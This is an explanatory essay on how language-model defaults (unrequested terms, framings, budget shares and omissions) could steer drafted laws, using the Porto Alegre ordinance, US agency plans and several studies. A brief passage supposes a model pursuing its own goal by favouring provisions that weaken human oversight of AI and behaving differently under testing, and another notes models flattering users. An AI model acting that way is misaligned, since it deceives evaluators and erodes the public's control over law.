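# How language model defaults could steer drafted law and policy without detection

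## How language models came to draft law, and what their defaults are

A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that writes text in response to a request. Since 2023, council members, legislative staff, government lawyers and outside groups have used language models to draft ordinances, bills and regulations. The request is nearly always much shorter than the law. For example, an official might ask for a rule that makes landlords repair broken heating promptly, without specifying how many days they have, whether the rule covers someone who lets out one spare room, who has to prove that the heating failed, or what the fine is for ignoring the rule. A usable draft needs these details, so the model supplies them.

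A model's default is what it writes when the request does not settle the matter. Most defaults are probably harmless, and some will be better than what a tired official would have written. The concern is steering, a consistent shift in the content of drafts in one direction, whether or not anyone intends it. If models tended to exempt small landlords from heating rules, towns that relied on the models would protect fewer tenants, quite possibly without any council having debated the exemption. A law's embedded objective is the aim that its definitions, thresholds, exceptions and enforcement rules serve in effect. In those towns, that objective would have shifted away from the aim the mayor announced.

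### From a political goal to a law

Most laws and rules go through roughly the same steps. Someone with authority has a political goal. Staff write a briefing on the problem and then a list of options. A drafter turns the chosen option into a first draft, including the operative text, the clauses that create duties, rights, powers and penalties. An explanatory note describes in plainer language what each clause does. Lawyers review the package, and then a legislature votes on it, or a minister or agency head signs it.

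American federal agencies follow a variant of this process, described in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). An agency generally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with a detailed justification. Courts can strike down the rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the reasoning is bad, so the justification carries legal weight that the explanation accompanying a statute mostly lacks.

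People now use models at every step between the goal and the approval. At the briefing stage, British officials used an in-house tool, Consult, to sort more than 50,000 submissions on water industry reform into themes. The government said this took about two hours and cost £240, plus 22 hours of checking by experts, according to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Another British system, Parlex, forecasts how members of parliament will react to a policy before anyone formally proposes it, and a third, Lex, generates explanatory notes for government bills. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes both in its survey *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.

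McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* gives an unusually specific account of the options step. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, used models to research how other states protect the data they hold about people. The search led her to California's approach, then to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and finally to a bill based on California's. She made the decision and checked it with people who knew the field, but her choice of which state's law to build on depended partly on which one the model brought up.

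Some tools review legal drafts. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that checks bills against drafting standards. In Estonia, a member of the public built an error-finder that flagged a drafting mistake that had let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister then urged parliament to use AI to check bills.

People still approve the law, and officials who comment on the subject tend to stress this. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports that Roberta Metsola told members in a meeting on AI that it can help draft amendments but that they must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, similarly separates gathering, organising and comparing knowledge from legislative judgment, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory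 Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). A first draft doesn't fit this division well because it involves both. The official in the heating example thinks she is asking for wording, but the draft she gets back contains four policy decisions.

Nobody knows very well how common any of this is. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2024 Inter-Parliamentary Union survey of 115 parliaments or chambers. It found that 29% used AI, mostly for minor technical jobs such as transcription. Only 3% used it for drafting bills and managing amendments, though 27% planned to use it for lawmaking. Because the survey went to institutions, it would miss an aide who pastes a clause into ChatGPT on her own account, and Bar-Siman-Tov suggests that private, unreported use may explain part of the low figure. *AI-drafted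 bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (The Next Web, 2026) relays Politico's finding that staff in Washington call such use routine and that it strains the office that checks their drafts. Politico also found that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written.

### Plans and documented use

Porto Alegre, Brazil, enacted the first law known to have come from a language model. In 2023, council member Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for help with a problem about replacing water meters, and the council unanimously passed the resulting ordinance. He had not told his colleagues where the text came from. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recount the episode in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security. They approve of his using ChatGPT but object to his not disclosing it.

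Virginia has also used AI on its regulations, mainly to find rules to cut. Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of the state's regulations on 11 July 2025. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51 Launching First-in-the-Nation Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the pilot as a way to reduce regulatory burdens. A start-up, Vulcan Technologies, supplied the software under a three-month, $150,000 contract due to end that August, WHRO (2025) reported. Vulcan's chief executive told Reason that the tool looks up the statute behind a regulation and checks whether the authority still holds. McQue reports that it can also generate proposed statutory or regulatory text. McQue also listed the US Department of Education as a user, but the chief executive denied this in a comment under the article, so reports of adoption in this field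 deserve some caution. Youngkin left office in January 2026. His successor, Abigail Spanberger, ordered her own review of regulation and permitting that month, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia (2026), but it is unclear whether that review uses Vulcan's software.

New Zealand ran a narrower trial in 2025, when its Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write first drafts of clause-by-clause explanatory notes. Stokel-Walker mentions the office's concerns about over-reliance and control of the data. No results seem to be public. Explanatory notes create no duties or penalties, so the trial did not include operative text. But a member of Parliament who read the notes instead of the bill would be relying on the model's selection of what to emphasize.

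The most ambitious American plan is the US Department of Transportation's, which ProPublica described in January 2026 from internal records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and expected Gemini to produce a draft rule in no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He then typed in keywords on a topic from the audience. The result looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part that has the force of law.

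A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the U.S. Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at that point. Public reporting has not since linked a rule in force to a Gemini draft. The department's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* still lists "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a way to reduce regulatory burden. Its later AI policy, dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results in any final action document, but does not mention rulemaking by name. Under the policy, the department also deletes prompts and outputs after seven days unless someone files them as official records, which will make it hard to establish later what a drafter asked for and what the model added.

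The United Arab Emirates and Albania have mostly announced plans so far. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office for the Emirates whose AI would regularly suggest updates to the law and speed up legislation by as much as 70%. It is not publicly known which laws, if any, have come out of it. Albania wants AI to help bring its national law into line with that of the European Union. IE University's *The Brief #010 AI to draft legislation?* reports that the justice ministry already uses AI to find overlaps between laws, but it names no statute that the larger project has produced. Albania's project leaves less to a model than the others do, because the EU text fixes much of the content, though an EU directive sets a result and lets each country choose the form and methods.

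### Where a default comes from

A model acquires its defaults in stages, starting with the text its developer trains it on. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that how people have written about a policy problem may well shape what a model writes about it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly told McQue that models learn from existing statutes, so a legislator who wants to depart from past practice may get a draft that stays close to it.

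Developers then tune the model. People, or another model applying written principles, compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Hardly any human raters will have had the burden of proof in housing law in mind, but a general preference for caution or agreeable compromise can still affect how the model drafts a clause on it.

The model also receives hidden instructions from the provider, usually called the system prompt, before the user's first word. *Some First Principles* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a system prompt telling it to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. Ascher could not tell whether the prompt or the underlying model was responsible. An official using a commercial drafting tool would find this even harder to judge, because she usually has not seen the system prompt.

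The last layer is the request. A short request leaves more to the model, and the Transportation Department's keywords come close to leaving everything to its defaults. A longer request specifies more, but it can also bias what the model fills in. Models tend to agree with the views they detect in a user, and over a long conversation they can start to treat the user's premises as established. Priestley sees a particular risk for legislators, because they often use a model while building a case for something they already want to pass.

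A model can also give different answers to the same request, so a default is a tendency across many runs. An aide who receives one draft with a 14-day repair deadline cannot tell from it whether the model writes 14 days in nine drafts out of ten or in only one.

A default that steers drafting can arise in three ways. First, it may come from the training data without anyone choosing it, as when most laws in the data exempt small landlords and the model's drafts do the same. Second, a developer may have chosen it. Experts whom McQue interviewed worried in particular about AI companies shaping what their models write about AI regulation. When Priestley asked models about the harms of AI, they gave her evidence against themselves, which surprised her. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few questions from one legislator cannot rule out a subtler bias. Third, training may leave a model with an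 objective that nobody wanted it to have. Flattery of the user is a mild and familiar example. Developers wanted helpful answers, but training on people's approval also rewarded pleasing ones. A more serious, hypothetical example is a model that favours provisions weakening human oversight of AI because they serve some goal of its own.

Once a draft exists, the origin of the default behind it makes little difference. The exemption for small landlords is the same sentence whichever way it arose, goes to the same reviewer, and binds the same tenants if it passes. Evidence about how drafts influence people and how reviewers miss things therefore applies to all three origins. The origin does affect the remedy and, to some extent, the difficulty of testing. A model with a goal of its own might behave differently under testing, whereas a quirk of the training text will not.

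### Why some researchers worry, and why others are hopeful

A bad default in an email mostly harms the sender, but one in a law binds people who had no part in writing it. Laws are also slow to repeal, because repealing a statute usually takes the same procedure as passing it, and by then businesses and households have arranged their affairs around it. Some laws determine who may sue, who must report and who may inspect, so a slanted clause in one of them can weaken the means by which people would discover such clauses.

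*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) places this in a wider argument that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people influence them both explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because these systems have always needed human labour and thought. Governments need taxpayers, officials use discretion, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI takes over the work, the implicit influence fades and the explicit influence weakens with it. For law, the paper describes a future in which politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it, and what the existing law is. In its most extreme version, the rules come to suit machines better than people, and citizens need AI to understand the laws they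 live under.

All this is reasoning about mechanisms, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no measurements of drafting. Their paper, from January 2025, treats AI drafting of legislation as a future possibility, though Porto Alegre had already done it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. That objection matters for the permanent disempowerment of humanity, where the argument of Kulveit and colleagues ends, because it would require AI that outcompetes people at almost everything. It matters much less for an official who leaves the details of a housing rule to a chatbot, which was already possible with the AI available in 2023.

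Schneier and Sanders are less worried about machine-written law itself. People make drafting mistakes too, and they point out that a single typo in a 900-page statute nearly brought down the American health care reform before the Supreme Court excused the error in 2015. They fear that powerful people will use AI to write very complex law, with special cases for their friends and what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. This problem differs from defaults because the person using the AI asked for the loophole. They also think governments can use the same tools to spread power, for instance by helping the public contribute to legislation.

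A related hope is that models will strengthen understaffed legislatures against lobbyists. Schneier and Sanders observe that lawmakers now turn to AI for drafts where they used to rely on staffers, interns or lobbyists. Vermont's legislators have no offices and no paid staff. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters as a reason to consider AI, but warns that Caribbean laws are often not readily available online. A model has therefore probably read few of them and may fall back on the law of bigger countries. On the hopeful view, a model's default should be compared with the text the legislator would otherwise have used, which lobbyists sometimes write, rather than with an ideal draft.

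This seems correct but incomplete, because lobbyists have the models too. Vermont policy staff have told Priestley they worry about AI-written amendments reaching a committee without proper legal review, though she knows of no actual case. Also, when a landlords' association submits a draft that exempts small landlords, legislators can guess why and give the exemption less weight, but the same exemption from a chatbot has no visible sponsor. Whether legislatures gain on balance therefore depends on how far model drafts lean and how often anyone notices, both of which people can measure.

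### The four links

A default tendency affects the law only if four conditions are met: the model has the tendency; it appears in the draft, despite whatever the official put in the request; it survives review by colleagues, lawyers and members; and the text takes effect as law.

The chance that a default reaches enacted law is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links holding. If each probability were one half, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. A marked lean in a laboratory test could therefore have very little effect on enacted law. But if officials in a thousand towns each drafted one law with the same model, the same invented figures would give about sixty laws that lean the same way.

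Each link needs its own evidence. A model's answers to survey questions bear on only the first of the four links. The Porto Alegre case bears on the later links, because the council passed a draft that ChatGPT wrote and the ordinance took effect. But a single text cannot establish that the model tends to write certain provisions. To establish that, someone would have to give ChatGPT Rosário's request many times and see which provisions he hadn't asked for kept recurring.

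## Framings and terms that the model supplies unasked

Suppose a clerk in a seaside town types "write an ordinance on short-term rentals" into a language model. (The town and the drafts below are invented.) Her request doesn't say which problem the ordinance should address, and short-term rentals can cause several, such as housing shortages, noise, unpaid taxes and fires in old buildings. The model has to start from one of these. Its default framing is the description of the problem it adopts when the request gives none. It then has to write default terms, which are specific provisions that nobody asked for, such as a threshold or a fine.

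At least eight choices are open. Either of the two sets of answers below could become a competent ordinance that a town lawyer would approve.

| Choice | Housing draft | Visitor draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Keep homes available to year-round residents | Welcome visitors while limiting noise and fire risk |
| Definition | Any paid stay under 90 nights | Any paid stay under 30 nights |
| Who is covered | Owners, tenants who sublet, booking websites | Owners only |
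| Threshold | Main homes only, up to 60 nights a year | No cap on nights; two guests per bedroom |
| Burden of proof | Host proves that the flat is a main home | Town proves any breach |
| Penalty | $1,000 per unlawful night | A warning, then $250 per breach |
| Exemptions | Spare rooms, if the host is at home | Existing rentals, from the fire rules, for five years |
| Review date | After two years, with a count of homes regained | None |

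Both drafts do what the clerk asked. Under the housing draft, a company that owns eight flats and lets them to visitors all year would have to stop, because none of the flats is a host's main home. Under the visitor draft it would carry on, and a $250 fine would cost it perhaps a night or two of rent. But the housing draft has no rule on noise, so it wouldn't help the neighbours of a lawful rental, and its 90-night definition would also cover a nurse who needs a flat for an eight-week contract.

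A single term can substantially change a draft's embedded objective. Suppose the housing draft stayed the same, except that the town had to prove that a flat was not the host's main home. The goal in the purpose clause would still be homes for residents. But an inspector would have to establish where each suspected host sleeps, and a town with one inspector would rarely manage it. The embedded objective would then be close to that of the visitor draft, and a council member who read only the purpose clause would not know.

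Even if each of the eight choices had only three sensible settings, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 possible ordinances. The clerk could narrow these down with a longer request, or the model might prompt her for the town's preferences. In the best-documented real case, the model wrote a law from an official's one-sentence request.

### What ChatGPT added in Porto Alegre

Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal law that would stop the water department from charging property owners for a new meter when someone steals the old one. His request was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). A table from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council, shows the eight articles that ChatGPT wrote beside the version that the council's drafting staff made from them. The public can therefore see which terms came from the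 model, which is very unusual.

Several provisions in the model's draft go beyond the request. It required owners to report a theft immediately and gave the department 30 days to replace the meter. If the department missed the deadline, owners would not have to pay for water while they had no meter. The South China Morning Post reported that Rosário named the deadline and the waiver as the model's ideas. He told a Brazilian outlet that he kept the waiver because he liked it, "even though it wasn't mine."

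The model also added an exception that lets the department charge for the new meter if the owner was negligent, meaning that the theft happened because the owner had not taken "adequate" security measures. The draft doesn't define "adequate". Rosário had asked for a ban on charging, and the exception restores part of the department's power to charge. It may still be sensible policy, since an owner who never pays has less reason to lock the meter box.

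For most AI-drafted bills, people outside the office can't tell which parts the model wrote and which the staff wrote. In New York, the office of Assembly member Clyde Vanel had Auto-GPT, a program that runs ChatGPT repeatedly to work through a task, find a gap in state law and write a bill to fill it. The text on the New York State Senate's website gives landlords 30 days to supply a copy of the lease at a tenant's request, but lifts the duty if the tenant asks more than twice in a year. A Gizmodo reporter read that limit as a concession to landlords. The model may have supplied it by default, or a staff member may have added it.

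### A budget default with no party label

If Rosário's request had been run again, the model might have given the department 60 days. In April 2026, for *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) repeatedly asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4) to divide a national social budget. They gave each model the total for Spain or Germany and a short description of the country's problems, and asked for percentages that added up to 100. The spending list had twelve areas, split into 72 lines. Each model did this six times for each country, for 48 allocations in total.

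On average, the models allocated 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one to pensions and older people, about a third of the real European share of roughly 40% to 45%. Housing got 8.7% in Spain and 8.2% in Germany, compared with a real share of about 2%. Employment got about double its real share, and health got about two thirds of its real share.

The models agreed on the direction but not on the amounts. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8% in both countries. Claude gave them 25.6% in Spain, a stable default, with all six runs between 24% and 26%. DeepSeek was much less consistent, with Spanish runs ranging from 12% to 20% for pensions and from 7% to 24% for health. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed nearly the same division for both countries, although the prompts described different problems.

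This default doesn't clearly match left-wing or right-wing politics, so a test that looks for left or right stances on contested issues would probably miss it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán point out that a left-leaning model should spend more on redistributive items such as pensions and unemployment benefits, but these models cut pensions heavily. Cutting pensions to pay for housing isn't an obvious right-wing programme either. The researchers' explanation is that the models reflect what people argue about, such as housing and youth unemployment, more than what governments spend money on. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often these subjects occur in the training data.

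One of the study's weaknesses is that the Spanish prompt mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment, and the German one mentioned housing shortages in large cities. A model that spends more on housing is partly responding to the request. This doesn't explain the pension result, because both prompts also mentioned an ageing population.

The comparison with real spending is also rough, because the two sets of shares cover different areas. The reference shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing. The models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and migration, which left a smaller share for everything else. When only the five areas with a figure on both sides are compared, pensions get about 26% of the models' budgets and about 49% of real spending, which is roughly half their real share instead of a third. The same adjustment widens the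 gap for housing, which gets about six times its real share.

The list of budget lines may also have shaped the results. Five of its 72 lines concern pensions and seven concern housing, so an even split across the lines would give pensions 6.9% and housing 9.7%. GPT-4o's figure for pensions is close to an even split, and the four-model average for housing is slightly below one. The apparent preference for housing may therefore come partly from a habit of spreading money over whatever list the model receives. That habit would still be a default, but whoever writes the list could steer the result, knowingly or not. Claude doesn't fit this explanation, since it concentrated its budget on a few areas.

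Six runs per model and country is a small sample, and the significance tests make it look larger. For one comparison of pension spending, the authors report a Mann–Whitney U of 555. This statistic counts the pairs in which one group's value exceeds the other's, and two groups of six form only 36 pairs. The authors seem to have counted individual budget lines as separate observations, so their p-values are probably too low. Newer models have also since replaced all four models tested. Still, there is a large gap in the same direction in both countries. The authors were not looking for this gap, since they had predicted that the models would give housing too little.

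It is less clear that the models made an error. The reference figures show what governments spend, not necessarily what they should spend, and someone who thinks Spain neglects its young people could defend spending more on housing and less on pensioners. But public pensions are largely promises to people who have already paid contributions, and no finance minister could cut them by two thirds without rewriting the law. The prompt left open whether the budget had to keep those promises. An official who started from one of these allocations would have taken a side on that question, perhaps without realizing it.

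### Framing in summaries and in comments on rules

Framing is harder to measure than budget shares, which are numbers. In the largest attempt, *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC news articles. They counted a summary as framed if it interpreted the event through emphasis, omission, loaded wording or an assignment of blame. For example, a model wrote of a "growing scandal" where the human summary reported that a study had found donkey and goat meat in South African burgers.

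A jury of three language models labelled each summary as framed or unframed by majority vote. An expert then labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement with the jury was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the jury had labelled framed and 16.3% of those it had labelled unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the totals. If the jury labels a share *p* of a model's summaries framed, the corrected rate is 0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*), so a model with half its summaries labelled framed would have a corrected rate of 47%.

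Human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all of the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Small models often framed less than humans did, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Models with extra training on the BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. A legislature that trained a model on its own neutral briefings might see a similar drop, though nobody has tried this.

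The result is weaker evidence of steering than it might seem, because the benchmark does not record the direction of the framing. A model that framed every story in random directions would score very high but steer nobody. All 320 summaries that the experts checked were written by models, so the human figures depend on the assumption that the jury makes the same mistakes with human writing.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' comments on proposed US federal rules differed from comments that people had filed on the same rules. About 60% of the points made by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Arguments about what is right or fair made up under 5% of the model's points and 27% of people's. Gpt-5-mini also nearly always suggested adjusting a provision, and opposed one in only 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people.

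Some of this must come from the task, since the researchers asked the models how a rule should change, which invites adjustments. The task doesn't explain the shift towards procedure as well. If the same habit carries over to drafting, the clerk's rental ordinance would probably have careful provisions on notices and appeals and little on whether the town should have holiday flats at all.

### The missing test

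Nobody appears to have published the obvious test of giving models the same ordinary legislative request many times and comparing the resulting statutes clause by clause. The evidence on summaries, budgets and comments therefore bears on the first of the four links, whether models have default tendencies at all. The second link, whether those tendencies appear in drafted law, is still mostly guesswork.

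The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which language models wrote constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 sessions with models from six developers or product lines. In each session, one model played six or seven characters, including a libertarian and a pragmatist, who debated and voted on a constitution. The researchers sorted the 627 clauses in the 40 constitutions into 11 themes.

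About six themes appeared in all or most of the sessions, but otherwise each model had a recognisable profile. Half of the Z-AI model's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's. Prohibitions and the prevention of harm made up about 20% of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, but around 8% of those from Mistral and Z-AI. So the choice of model affected what the text contained, even though every model had the same instructions and cast of characters. It is uncertain whether this would happen with holiday lets. Thousands of towns have already regulated them, and models trained on the same ordinances might produce more similar drafts than they do on a subject with no law to copy.

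Other studies of legal drafting mostly measure the quality of the text. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) grades model-written contract clauses of 22 types on qualities such as legal soundness and completeness. Hill's *Legislation for AI Legislation with AI* compares the quality of ChatGPT's drafting with that of the Australian Law Council. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) tests how useful ChatGPT and Grok are on a defence procurement bill. A draft can do well on all of these measures and still favour one side, as both rental ordinances would.

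*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasons that models gave for Romanian bills with the official ones. The models did adequately on bills that followed a familiar template, but they struggled on politically unusual bills and tended to supply plausible-sounding reasons that had no basis. The study did not test whether models supply terms in the same way, but if they do, a legislator with an unusual aim would get the least faithful draft.

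Practical guidance can miss the problem too. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns policymakers about fabricated facts, biased training data, leaks of private information, loss of skill and dependence on suppliers, but does not list terms that a model supplies unasked. An official could follow its advice to check every fact in the visitor draft and find nothing wrong.

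### Why a supplied term tends to stay

A term in a draft still has to survive review, which is the third link. No experiment has followed model-supplied terms through a legislature, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from psychology, where "default" has the slightly different meaning of an option that takes effect unless the person changes it. For example, when an employer makes pension membership the default by enrolling all new staff and letting them opt out, more of them end up in the plan than if they had to sign up.

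Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out with opt-in arrangements. On average, the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies of yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default backfired.

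Researchers give three reasons why defaults work, and all three seem to apply to a draft law. People may take a default as advice, and a fluent legal text looks like the work of someone who knows what is normal. They may also treat it as the status quo, so once 30 days is in the draft, a member who prefers 14 has to argue for a change. And keeping the default takes less work than changing it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when a default came across as advice or as the status quo. The first number in the draft may also act as an anchor, pulling later proposals towards it.

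The size of the effect is disputed because journals are more likely to publish studies that find one. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Later, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed more than 200 studies of a wider set of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after they adjusted for the bias, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.23, with weak evidence that the effect was real.

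That group also includes other changes to how a choice is structured, so 0.12 is not an estimate for defaults alone. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages close to zero, but still named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives 0.58 for defaults, based on only 14 results (range 0.17 to 1.00). White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites policy studies in which defaults did not increase donations and sometimes had no significant effect on vaccination. Defaults probably do influence people, but by less than the 2019 figure suggests and by an amount that is hard to predict for a new setting.

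A term that a model supplies in a draft law should be more likely to stay than a ticked box on a pension form. Someone filling in the form can see that there is a choice, but a reviewer who reads "within 30 days" may never think of it as one option among several. However, laws also have opponents and paid lawyers, and affected businesses read the clauses that will cost them money. The booking websites, for example, would certainly find the housing draft's rule about them. The terms most likely to stay are presumably the ones that no organised group cares about.

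Schneier's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* describes research on model bills, which outside groups write for legislators to adopt. The legislators who copied the most text from these bills sat in the legislatures with the fewest resources. They kept text that others had supplied because they had little capacity to write their own. A town clerk who drafts with a chatbot is in much the same position.

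Spangher and colleagues matched proposed American rules with the final versions and found that 57% of the provisions survived, most of them unchanged. This base rate for provisions in general is close to the invented figure of one half used earlier for each link. But it describes proposals that agencies had already reviewed internally, and it doesn't distinguish terms that someone chose deliberately from terms that nobody thought about.

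In Porto Alegre, the unrequested terms survived editing. The council's drafting staff kept the 30-day deadline, the waiver and the negligence exception. They improved the articles by replacing "owner" with "user of the service", which also covers tenants, and by deleting a clause that let the water department write supplementary rules. They also noticed that the justification broke off mid-sentence and asked for a complete one, but left ChatGPT's new version unchanged.

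The council's lawyers reviewed the bill next. Their preliminary opinion, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), explicitly leaves the merits to the elected members. It notes that the user is normally responsible for a meter and finds that a law may shift that responsibility to the city, but it does not discuss the deadline or the exception. The constitution and justice committee then checked whether the council had the power to pass such a law and approved the bill by seven votes to none, including Rosário's, according to the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023).

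Porto Alegre's mayor signed *Lei Complementar nº 993* (Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023) on 23 November 2023 with all three terms in it. A resident whose meter disappears is now entitled to a new one within 30 days, a period that ChatGPT chose. She may have to pay for it if the city can prove that her security measures were not "adequate", a word that ChatGPT also chose and that the law does not define.

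## Options and voices that a draft leaves out

Neither of the ordinances that the seaside clerk might have received includes a tax on each night's stay, which could help pay for year-round housing, or a cap on the number of rental permits. Many real towns use one or the other. A council member could check every line of either draft, find nothing wrong, and vote without having considered a tax or a cap.

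An omission is harder to notice than an error. A reviewer can catch an error by looking up something in the text, such as a citation or a deadline. When a draft or briefing leaves out a workable alternative, the text contains nothing to look up, so she has to know about the alternative already or stop to ask what other options exist.

Automatic checks can have the same weakness. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate it with an invented debate on office spending. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They scored several summaries of the debate with BERTScore and ROUGE-2, two standard measures of how closely a summary matches its source. A summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71 on BERTScore and 0.69 on ROUGE-2, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62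 and 0.07. A developer who chose a summarising tool by these scores might well pick one that leaves out a speaker's view.

### What control over the options is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the classic model of this kind of power. An "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters can accept or reject it but cannot propose another. If they reject it, they get whatever the law provides, which may be last year's budget or nothing.

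An invented example shows how this could work with a single official. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly a town regulates holiday lets, from no rules to a complete ban. Current law is at 20. The official's ideal is 50, and she judges any law by its distance from 50. If she has to accept or reject a single draft, she will accept anything up to 80, which, like current law, is 30 points from her ideal. (Romer and Rosenthal likewise assume that a tie counts as a yes.) A drafter who prefers 75 can therefore propose 75, and she will accept it.

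If amending the draft took no effort, the official would change it to 50, the value she prefers, whatever the drafter wrote. In practice, an amendment takes time, legal advice and perhaps an argument with colleagues. If she would accept a draft up to 10 points from 50 to avoid all this, she will leave any draft from 40 to 60 unamended.

| Official's situation | Drafts she accepts unamended | Law if the draft says 58 | Law if the draft says 75 |
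|---|---|---|---|
| Take it or leave it | 20 to 80 | 58 | 75 |
| Amending costs 10 points | 40 to 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Amending is free | 50 only | 50 | 50 |

Romer and Rosenthal's setter wants the largest possible budget and knows exactly what the voters will tolerate. A language model's defaults can have an effect even if the model has no aim and knows nothing about the official. If its drafts consistently come out at 58 for strictness, and officials amend a draft only when it is more than 10 points from what they want, every town whose official wanted 50 will get 58. But a default without an aim behind it has less influence than a strategic drafter. A drafter who preferred 75 and understood the official would write 60, the strictest draft the official would leave alone. If the default were 75, the official would amend it back to 50.

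The setter gains more power as the fallback gets worse. If current law stood at 5 instead of 20, the official would accept a take-it-or-leave-it draft as high as 95. If it stood at 60, she would accept nothing above 60. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this on school budgets in Oregon, where districts needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount based on their 1916 budgets. In many districts that amount was zero. Under their model, these districts would spend more than otherwise similar ones, because voters who rejected a proposed budget would have been left with no local school budget. This suggests that a language model's defaults could influence the outcome most on new subjects, where there is no law yet and almost any competent draft looks better than nothing.

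The 1978 model makes strong assumptions: there is one vote on one quantity, everybody is certain of the consequences, and each voter has a single favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make a series of proposals, each fitted to what has already passed. They found that in many settings, including disputes over how to divide money, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting law, even when voters think ahead. This result requires a setter who plans several steps in advance. That could describe a lobbyist or a model that had acquired an objective of its own, but not a model that only has a habit picked up from training data.

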